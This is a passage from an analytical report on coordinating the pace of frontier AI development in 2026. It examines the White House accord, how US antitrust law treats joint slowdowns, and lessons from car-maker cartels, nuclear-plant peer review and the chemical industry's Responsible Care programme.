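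The accord limits neither compute nor release. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. One company's clean report may therefore mean something quite different from another's. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

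Huang and Zuckerberg both signed, although neither had supported a slowdown. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the labs' technology. Their signatures are consistent with the view that the accord is shallow, since people who disagree about slowing down can all comply with it.

On 3 December the companies and officials set dates for an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called "nonbinding". Besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA (2026). The controls must cover "critical areas" that the parties have not fully defined (IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026)).

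The accord could still matter for later agreements. Its signers promised to meet regularly to set standards, so Meta and xAI would meet with the three companies planning the authority. If all six hired only auditors that the authority had certified, its standards would affect companies that never joined it. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

### Paris, London and the limits that governments imposed

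The Paris call of 9 November comes slightly closer to a limit. It provides for independent testing, which only adds a check, and for shutting down failing systems, which could reduce its signers' sales. But a shutdown would come only after the kind of failure that a release norm is meant to prevent. Google did not sign the call, so even the three companies planning a common authority did not all agree to it.

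Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the British government's testing institute. The US government reportedly asked for models to be withheld from the institute. If so, a government can weaken outside testing even when a developer is willing to accept it. Neither Anthropic's decision nor the reported request limits compute or delays a release.

Amodei's third step has made little progress beyond information sharing. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his call as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. He has since welcomed White House moves towards an incident hotline with China, which would help the two countries warn each other but would not restrict either.

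In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Three (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) add checks. The other two, a pace for the frontier as a whole and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, would restrict what companies can build. Anthropic has taken some steps towards the principles on its own, including delaying its next model's pretraining, but Amodei is asking legislators to make the principles binding.

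Governments had already shown they could impose limits. The export controls mentioned earlier kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The two rivals therefore lost sales under much the same rule within months of each other, without having to trust each other to comply or be persuaded by a joint body.

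## What competition law allows, and when joint technical groups became cartels

When US officials delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, neither company had to ask whether competition (antitrust) law allowed the delay. If the companies had agreed on the same delay between themselves, their customers could have sued them. US antitrust law is strict with rivals that agree to sell less or to improve their products more slowly, because customers then tend to pay more or get less.

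### How US courts judge agreements between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A company that delays its own product without any agreement with a competitor does not break this ban. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se and condemn them without considering the companies' reasons.

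Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as per se illegal. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way, since the companies would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

The companies might lose even if a court did consider their reasons. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethical rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would push its members into cheap and unsafe work. The Supreme Court held that courts may ask only whether an agreement helps or harms competition, because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. It therefore did not decide whether the society was right about safety. A developer that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that competition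 makes AI dangerous would be making almost the same argument as the society. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend than agreements to delay releases. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic pipe out of its electrical code. The plastic pipe's maker sued and won $11.4 million. But the Supreme Court recognised that private safety standards can help buyers if experts set them on technical merit and the procedure is fair. Rival AI developers could probably agree on how to test models, as long as they didn't use the tests to shut out a competitor.

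### Where the different kinds of joint work fall

The antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity covers technical information such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. It does not cover prices, output, customers, costs or business plans, as Mondaq explains. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law, in an act set to expire unless renewed. This is a precedent for a narrow exemption on safety grounds, but not for one that covers agreements to delay releases.

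No court has ruled on most of these activities for AI, so the table gives likely treatment only.

| Joint work | Likely treatment | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks and incident reports | Usually lawful | Including launch dates or customer details |
| Testing each other's models | Usually lawful | Revealing the plans behind an unreleased model |
| A common testing standard | Probably lawful if the procedure is fair | Using it to keep a rival out |
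| A release norm | Suspect, possibly illegal per se | Binding promises and penalties |
| A compute limit | Suspect, possibly illegal per se | Applying it whatever the tests show |

The legal risk of a release norm depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if they all sign a contract to pause. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this version easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

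A compute limit looks even more like an ordinary limit on output, because it would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists limits on training compute, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI as forms of coordination that each raise their own antitrust questions. The firm also thinks the framing matters, because a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

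### Asking the government in advance

Companies that are unsure whether a plan is legal can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. In 2014 the department used such a letter to clear a proposed platform for sharing information about cyber threats. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it promised answers within seven days for projects related to the emergency.

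A favourable letter covers only the conduct that the companies described, and the department can change its mind. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, although Mondaq notes that courts may find official guidance persuasive.

The antitrust agencies have had no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors for almost two years. They withdrew their guidelines from 2000 in December 2024 and asked the public in early 2026 what should replace them, according to a Justice Department announcement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still working on the update in July. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI.

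Under the old guidelines' safety zone, the agencies would not normally challenge a joint research venture if at least three independent rivals could do similar research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have met this condition by pointing to Meta, xAI and a Chinese developer. But the zone never covered agreements that are illegal per se, so bringing it back would help with joint testing but not with a plain agreement to delay.

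### The dispute over a waiver

Felstead recounts that in June 2026, before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

By contrast, OpenAI's Altman replied that the company did not have to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before working to give the public more confidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Lehane, also of OpenAI, saw no need for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to get a waiver to talk about safety.

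The two companies may disagree less than this suggests. Altman and Lehane were defending safety work and conversations, which the law mostly allows already, and neither claimed that rivals could lawfully agree to delay their models. Amodei's wording also covers only conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would protect an actual agreement to slow down, whereas a waiver for conversations would mostly reassure the companies' lawyers.

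Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department, distrusted the request because the companies were also asking for regulation. Regulation could keep newcomers out, and an exemption could then let the established companies stop competing with each other. When companies ask for both, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

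Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and promised a meeting to anyone at a frontier lab who had a concern. A meeting gives a company no legal protection, but it could lead to a review letter.

Two officials from the previous administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the antitrust division, said that real collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", Mondaq reports. Kanter is probably right about shared tests and threat reports, but his answer doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on a release norm.

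Smaller developers feared that the largest companies would use a waiver to set the terms for everyone else. Gomez of Cohere, for example, objected to these companies writing rules "behind an antitrust waiver". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao called the waiver request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argued that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety.

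Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but favoured guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards and justified them on safety grounds. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. Enforcers from both parties also oppose an exemption, so guidance on joint testing seems much more likely than an exemption for a slowdown.

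### Customers sue over the slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (SpaceXAI), seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported the essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the July letter from employees as an earlier step.

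The AI subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives' praise for the same essay does not prove that by itself. They will also need evidence of harm. Another federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the consumers offered no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) covers both that ruling and the new suit. The subscribers could face the same difficulty, especially since the companies kept launching products after September.

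Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That decision doesn't show whether the claims are strong. But the companies are already paying lawyers to defend a slowdown even though no written agreement has come to light, and a signed release norm would give plaintiffs much more evidence.

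### A real barrier or an excuse

Antitrust law complicates shared testing and warnings but does not prevent them. The Frontier Model Forum's members reached their information-sharing agreement despite it, after about a year of preparation. Embedded evaluators need no agreement between competitors. Some legal doubt remains, however, even about shared testing and warnings. When a journalist asked in April 2026 about sharing evidence of Chinese copying, the acting antitrust chief would say only that "it's certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

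Antitrust damages are a real barrier to a release norm or compute limit. People who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a six-month delay makes each of 10 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less. The loss is $120 million, so the companies would owe $360 million if they lost the suit. A court can make any one of them pay the whole amount, and federal law gives that company no right to recover a share from the others.

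Felstead also points out that a pause works best with firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification and consequences for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Companies could avoid leaving such evidence by keeping their promises vague, but vague promises are easier to break. If a court found the agreement illegal, a company that kept its word could not expect the court to enforce the agreement against one that didn't.

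In the repeated game described earlier, if legal risk reduces each company's earnings from 3 to 2.5 while both hold back, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to about 42%. A larger prize for racing alone had raised it to 75%. A waiver of competition law would therefore make an agreement easier, but it wouldn't produce one where competition is strong enough to break it.

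To show that competition law is stopping it from agreeing to a release norm, a company could write down a specific norm and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The proposal could state which test triggers a delay, how long the delay lasts and who decides. If the department refused, the company's complaint about the law would be much more convincing. Officials have less reason to believe a company that keeps asking for a general waiver without describing how it would use one.

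### American car makers and smog

Antitrust officials have reasons to worry about technical cooperation. In two cases, car makers met to work on cleaner exhausts, and authorities accused them of agreeing to reduce emissions later, or by less, than they could have.

By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. American car makers began joint research on pollution controls in 1953 through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In 1955 they agreed to share their patents on these controls with each other free of charge. The agreement could have spread good inventions quickly, but it also meant no company could get ahead of the others by inventing a better device.

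In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had agreed to install pollution controls only on a common date, and had agreed at least three times to try to delay them. In 1961, for example, they allegedly agreed to wait until the 1963 models to equip cars sold outside California with a device that controlled engine fumes. The department claimed that they could have fitted it to the 1962 models and that some companies had been willing to.

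The companies also allegedly agreed in 1964 to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. That June, California approved four devices made by other firms, and this approval made exhaust controls compulsory under state law. The car makers then found they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models. Outside firms thus ended the delay, and an outside developer could end a joint AI slowdown in a similar way.

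The companies settled in 1969 without admitting the allegations, so no trial tested them. They paid no fine. The settlement banned them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls, restricted their exchange of confidential technical information, and made them license the patents to others for free. States, cities and farmers also sued for damages, but these claims largely failed.

### German car makers and diesel exhaust

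The facts of the European case are firmer because the companies admitted taking part. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Their system sprayed a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Removing more of these gases uses more fluid.

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the companies had used these meetings between 2009 and 2014 to avoid competing on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and they reached a common view of a car's average AdBlue use.

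Tank size and range together limit how clean a car can be, though they look like harmless engineering details. For example, a hypothetical 16-litre tank that has to last 16,000 kilometres allows the car to use one litre per 1,000 kilometres. Doubling that rate would require a 32-litre tank or a refill after 8,000 kilometres. Once every company has agreed to the same tank size and range, none has to fear that a rival will advertise a cleaner car.

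The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for holding back technical development, without price fixing or customer sharing, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason.

The Commission objected to only part of the group's work. It accepted the common design for the opening through which drivers refill the AdBlue tank, the quality standards for AdBlue and the joint software platform for dosing it. The same companies could therefore do lawful and unlawful work in one series of technical meetings. An AI testing group could make a similar mistake if its members agreed that no model needs to pass more than a certain set of safety tests. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete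 on safety, and such an agreement would end that competition.

### What studies of joint research found

Two car cases can't show how often joint research leads to collusion, because prosecutors never pursue most research ventures and the ones they do pursue are the worst. Economists have therefore looked for signs of collusion in large sets of ventures. A 1984 US law encouraged companies to register joint research with the antitrust agencies. Companies that register pay only the actual damages if they lose a suit, instead of three times as much, and their filings give researchers a record of who worked with whom.

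In *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2014), Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts combined these filings with data on companies' market shares. If joint research makes the members more efficient, they can lower their prices and win customers from outsiders. If they use the venture to sell less and keep prices high, they lose some customers, so a fall in their market share is a sign of collusion. The study also corrected for the fact that companies choose which ventures to join.

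It found this sign where direct competitors belonged to large networks of overlapping ventures. Companies that didn't compete appeared to become more efficient through their ventures. The method infers collusion from falling market shares, not recorded agreements, so it could falsely indicate collusion when shares fall for another reason. It could also miss collusion if the research helped members enough to hide the loss of customers.

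*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Goeree and Helland, 2009) uses a change in the law to test whether companies join research ventures to collude. In 1993 the Justice Department made it easier for a cartel member to escape prosecution by being the first to confess. This made collusion riskier but did not change the scientific value of joint research, so if companies joined ventures only for the research, the change should have made no difference. Using data on ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, Goeree and Helland found that the chance of joining a given venture fell by about a third among telecommunications companies and among computer and semiconductor makers, and by about 27% among oil refiners.

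These are relative changes, so if a company had a 3% chance of joining a particular venture before, a fall of a third would leave it with a 2% chance. Some companies may have stayed away from lawful ventures because they were more afraid of prosecutors, so the result doesn't mean that a third of ventures were cartels. Other changes in these industries during the 1990s could also have affected the estimates.

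*Does R&D Cooperation Facilitate Price Collusion?* (Suetens 2008) reports a laboratory experiment that avoids some of these problems. Pairs of players acted as competing companies and chose how much to spend on research and what price to charge. Pairs that could make binding research agreements colluded more on prices. This matches the question about AI more closely than the precedent experiments described earlier, because cooperation carried over from research to the market, but colluding on prices made both players richer.

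The finding about networks is the most worrying for AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already meet in the Forum, in the talks on a standards authority and as signers of the White House accord. Some large technology companies also own parts of the developers. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at about 27% and notes that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Each extra venture gives the companies another chance to collude, though none of this is evidence that they do.

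### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

A standard model of a cartel, the repeated game, also explains how two developers could keep a promise to hold back. A joint body that teaches rivals to trust each other therefore makes both a safety agreement and a cartel easier.

The car cases do support carry-over. The German companies had the same advantages that an AI testing group would have, including common measurements, engineers who knew each other and years of successful small projects. But their agreements were easy to keep because they saved the companies money. A bigger tank costs more and wins few customers, so no company had much reason to break the agreement. In the repeated game, if the payoff for breaking a promise is 3.2 rather than 5, a 2.5% chance of getting caught is enough for a company to keep it. The car makers' cooperation is therefore weak evidence that AI developers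 could keep a promise to give up a valuable model.

A joint slowdown works like a cartel, whatever its members intend, if the companies mainly save money on data centres while customers wait longer for better models. It benefits the public if the companies give up profitable sales of a model that would mostly have harmed people other than its customers. The wording of the agreement may be identical in both cases, so officials are unlikely to accept the companies' own description of it.

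Some rules would make abuse harder. Members could agree on a minimum level of safety and leave everyone free to exceed it, which would have ruled out the German tank agreement. They could publish the test that triggers a delay, let any developer join on the same terms, and end each delay automatically unless an outside body renews it. They would also have to keep prices, launch dates and product plans out of the talks.

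Giving the information to a neutral evaluator would help protect secrets, but it may not solve the legal problem. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit accusing Atlantic City casinos of giving private data to the same pricing software, knowing that their competitors did too. In 2025 a different appeals court, whose rulings bind the California judge in the AI subscribers' case, upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over Las Vegas casinos, as The Legal 500 explains. If an evaluator inside several AI companies used their private data to tell each one when to hold back, plaintiffs could compare the evaluator to the casinos' pricing software.

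Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Rivals could still supply the tests and thresholds through a joint body. Their cooperation would then lead to a limit on releases without the companies promising each other anything. However, legislators would need independent experts to check that the companies hadn't set the thresholds to suit themselves.

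## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: peer review with and without penalties

The car makers used technical meetings to avoid spending money on cleaner exhausts. American nuclear operators and chemical companies set up joint bodies with the opposite stated aim of raising members' standards above what the law required. Each industry acted after a disaster had hurt the reputation of all its companies. A nuclear operator that falls short of the standards can lose money or even its permission to run a reactor, but for many years chemical companies faced almost no penalty.

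### How the nuclear institute reviews a plant

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and they pay for it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, describes INPO's board as made up of utility executives, advised by a council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry.

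Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could hurt the owners of all the others. After Three Mile Island, for example, the NRC issued no new operating licences for about a year, even to companies that had done nothing wrong.

Traditionally, a team from the institute spends about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. Some of its members are peers, meaning engineers and operators on loan from other companies' plants. The team watches the staff run the control room, repair equipment and practise for emergencies, and compares what it sees with the institute's standards.

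The team reports its findings to the plant's managers and the chief executive of the company that owns the plant. The institute then gives the plant a score, with 1 as the best. It doesn't publish the scores or the findings, and when it passes lessons on to other plants, it usually leaves out the plant's name. Staff can therefore admit mistakes to the team more freely, but the public can't check whether the scores are fair.

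Chief executives do learn each other's scores at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant scored badly has to face peers whose own companies would suffer if that plant had an accident. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought this pressure could work in other industries too. Its *Changing Business as Usual* says that chief executives can push their peers to improve.

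A bad score can also raise a plant's insurance premium. Utilities insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they jointly own. Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the NRC, claims that a US plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces the institute's founding to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners share the bill if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own liability insurance covers. But in 1979 the law capped each owner's share at $5 million per reactor, much less than a utility would lose if its reactor stood idle for a year. Fear that the government would close more plants was probably a stronger motive for founding the institute.

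The institute has the backing of the NRC, which can fine an operator or shut down its reactor. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the institute had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how severe the consequences can be. The NRC closed its two reactors in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty, and the reactors stayed shut for about two years. The institute, which had criticised the plant for years, told the owner in early 1988 that its top management was at fault. The company's two most senior executives left soon afterwards.

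In the repeated game described earlier, a company could punish a cheating rival only by racing, which also reduced its own profits. Nuclear operators don't have this problem, because when the NRC closes a badly run reactor, the owner bears most of the loss and the others can carry on as before.

### Whether the plants became safer

According to industry figures, a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Each of these shutdowns means that something has gone wrong, so the fall suggests that operators ran their plants much better. It is unclear how much the institute contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

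Industry sources give the institute only part of the credit. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, attributes two decades of improvement to the utilities, the NRC and the institute, and to rules that focus on the largest risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of the institute says the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit. But King and Lenox report that Rees considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

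Researchers can't settle this by comparing members with outsiders, because every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to the institute. Peer review has also missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The institute and the NRC had both visited the plant for years without noticing the corrosion. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection by several weeks, until a planned shutdown.

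### What changed when reactors began to compete

When the institute began, most utilities were local monopolies, and regulators set their prices to let them recover their costs and earn a return. From the late 1990s many states opened their wholesale electricity markets to competition. Utilities then sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected better management.

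Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions by comparing how several safety measures changed at the reactors that were sold with how they changed at the others over the same period. To use made-up numbers, if yearly incidents fell from 10 to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the rest, this method would attribute only 2 of the 4 fewer incidents to the sales, because incidents also fell by 2 at the reactors that weren't sold.

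Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation, and that the reactors also generated more electricity. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), she wrote more cautiously that safety had not got worse and may have improved.

Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is idle. The old pricing system protected utilities from much of this loss, so competition may have given owners more reason to prevent breakdowns.

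This is good evidence against the claim that market pressure always erodes safety. But it comes from an industry where the safer choice often brings in more money, whereas a company that follows a release norm gives up sales. The institute and the NRC also oversaw both groups of reactors throughout, so the study can't show what competition would have done without them.

A count of ordinary incidents can't measure the chance of a meltdown, which is very rare and would mostly harm people who don't own the reactor. The economists Wolak and Taylor admire the institute's monitoring and strong incentives, but they think the new electricity markets have created conflicts between public safety and profit that may require changes in regulation. Hausman noted in a 2014 article for LSE that the fleet was ageing and that some plants might struggle to stay profitable. Owners have less reason to invest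 in a reactor they are about to close permanently.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Nash found that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government sees as dangerous or unable to control themselves.

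The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices. The codes listed areas to work on but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

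Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by 2000. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute the weak enforcement partly to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

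King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the government's inventory of toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by the size of spill a company had to report, which ranged from one pound for the most dangerous chemicals to 5,000 pounds for the mildest. A pound of the most dangerous chemicals therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

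Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. After the programme began, non-members started to improve faster, but members didn't. In the simplest comparison, members reduced their pollution relative to similar plants more slowly than non-members did.

When King and Lenox looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving, they found no significant effect. Few companies had joined or left, so this test could easily have missed an effect. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than outsiders, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

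Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, illustrates the method with the chemical company Dow. If New Jersey makes Dow clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow. A Dow plant in Louisiana then also becomes a member, although nothing else has changed for it. The researchers compared such plants with similar ones outside the programme to estimate the effect of membership itself.

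They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back almost four years. The method assumes that a cleaner process in New Jersey doesn't spread to Louisiana. If it did spread, membership would look better than it was, so this weakness can't explain the result in the Dow example.

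The programme did better on accidents. The same two economists found that between 1988 and 2001 members had fewer accidents than comparable non-members, by roughly 3 per 100 plants a year with one method and 0.7 with another. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no such difference for 1995 to 2010. They suggest that only the early years and early members benefited, or that other companies caught up.

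An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while a steady release of toxic gas mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore have their own reasons to use a rival's advice on preventing explosions. If that explains the difference, Responsible Care helped members share knowledge but could not make them do something that mainly benefited others. A norm on AI releases would have to make developers do things that mainly benefit others.

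### Companies that join for cover

A dirty company gains more than a clean one from looking responsible, because activists, regulators and courts are more likely to target it. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance. After an accident, a member can say that it followed accepted industry practice. This works as long as outsiders can't see what the company really does.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection and moral hazard among the problems of self-regulation programmes. Adverse selection means the wrong companies join, and moral hazard means members stop making an effort once they're in.

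Suppose membership costs every company 1 in fees, and the reputation it brings is worth 3 to a clean company and 5 to a dirty one. Following the code costs the dirty company another 8 but the clean company only another 1, because the clean company already does most of what the code requires. The clean company joins, follows the code and gains 1. The dirty company would lose 4 by doing the same, but gains 4 if it joins and ignores the code. Both therefore join, and the public can't tell from membership which company is clean.

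Now suppose an inspector has a 50% chance of catching a member that ignores the code, and a company that is caught loses 10 through fines and bad publicity. The dirty company's expected gain falls from 4 to −1, so it stays out. The clean company still gains 1. The penalty has changed who joins as well as how members behave, and the badge now distinguishes clean companies from dirty ones. If the dirty company lost nothing when caught, it would still gain 4 by joining.

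Having an industry body can be worse than having none in these conditions. A company that would have cleaned up under pressure from its neighbours may do less if membership removes that pressure. This could explain why members polluted more, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found.

### What outside certification changed

In the first few years of Responsible Care, nobody outside a member company checked that company's work under the programme. Members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer group, phoned 192 of their plants with nine questions. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers. When the consumer group repeated its survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to give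 the information the programme required.

The chemical makers' peer reviews checked a company's procedures but, unlike an audit, didn't identify regulatory violations. The nuclear institute's peer reviewers, by contrast, watch people at work, and a plant that does badly can expect its insurer or the NRC to take action.

The association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors in June 2002. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on Lenox's research that October, the association pointed to its new management system and independent checks. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal government report credited King and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the programme. The certification requirement took effect in 2005. Members had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew their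 certificates every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether certification reduced pollution. It compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for accidents, using 1,460 plants owned by 956 companies, and also found no significant effect. They had cited an early draft of the pollution study as evidence that certification reduced emissions, but the published version does not support that claim.

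These studies may have missed a small effect. Making the checks independent didn't make the code itself more demanding. The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors certified management practices, so a company with a good system for setting targets could pass even if the targets were modest.

### Penalties, rivalry and harder commitments

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care |
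|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Visiting teams that include peers | Members themselves, then also peers from 1996 and outside auditors from 2005 |
| Penalties | Higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives, reports to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
| Regulator's role | The NRC can act on the institute's findings | Regulators enforce the law separately |
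| Shared fate | Very strong | Strong, especially for well-known companies |
| Competition | Little at first, then more for about half of the reactors | Throughout |

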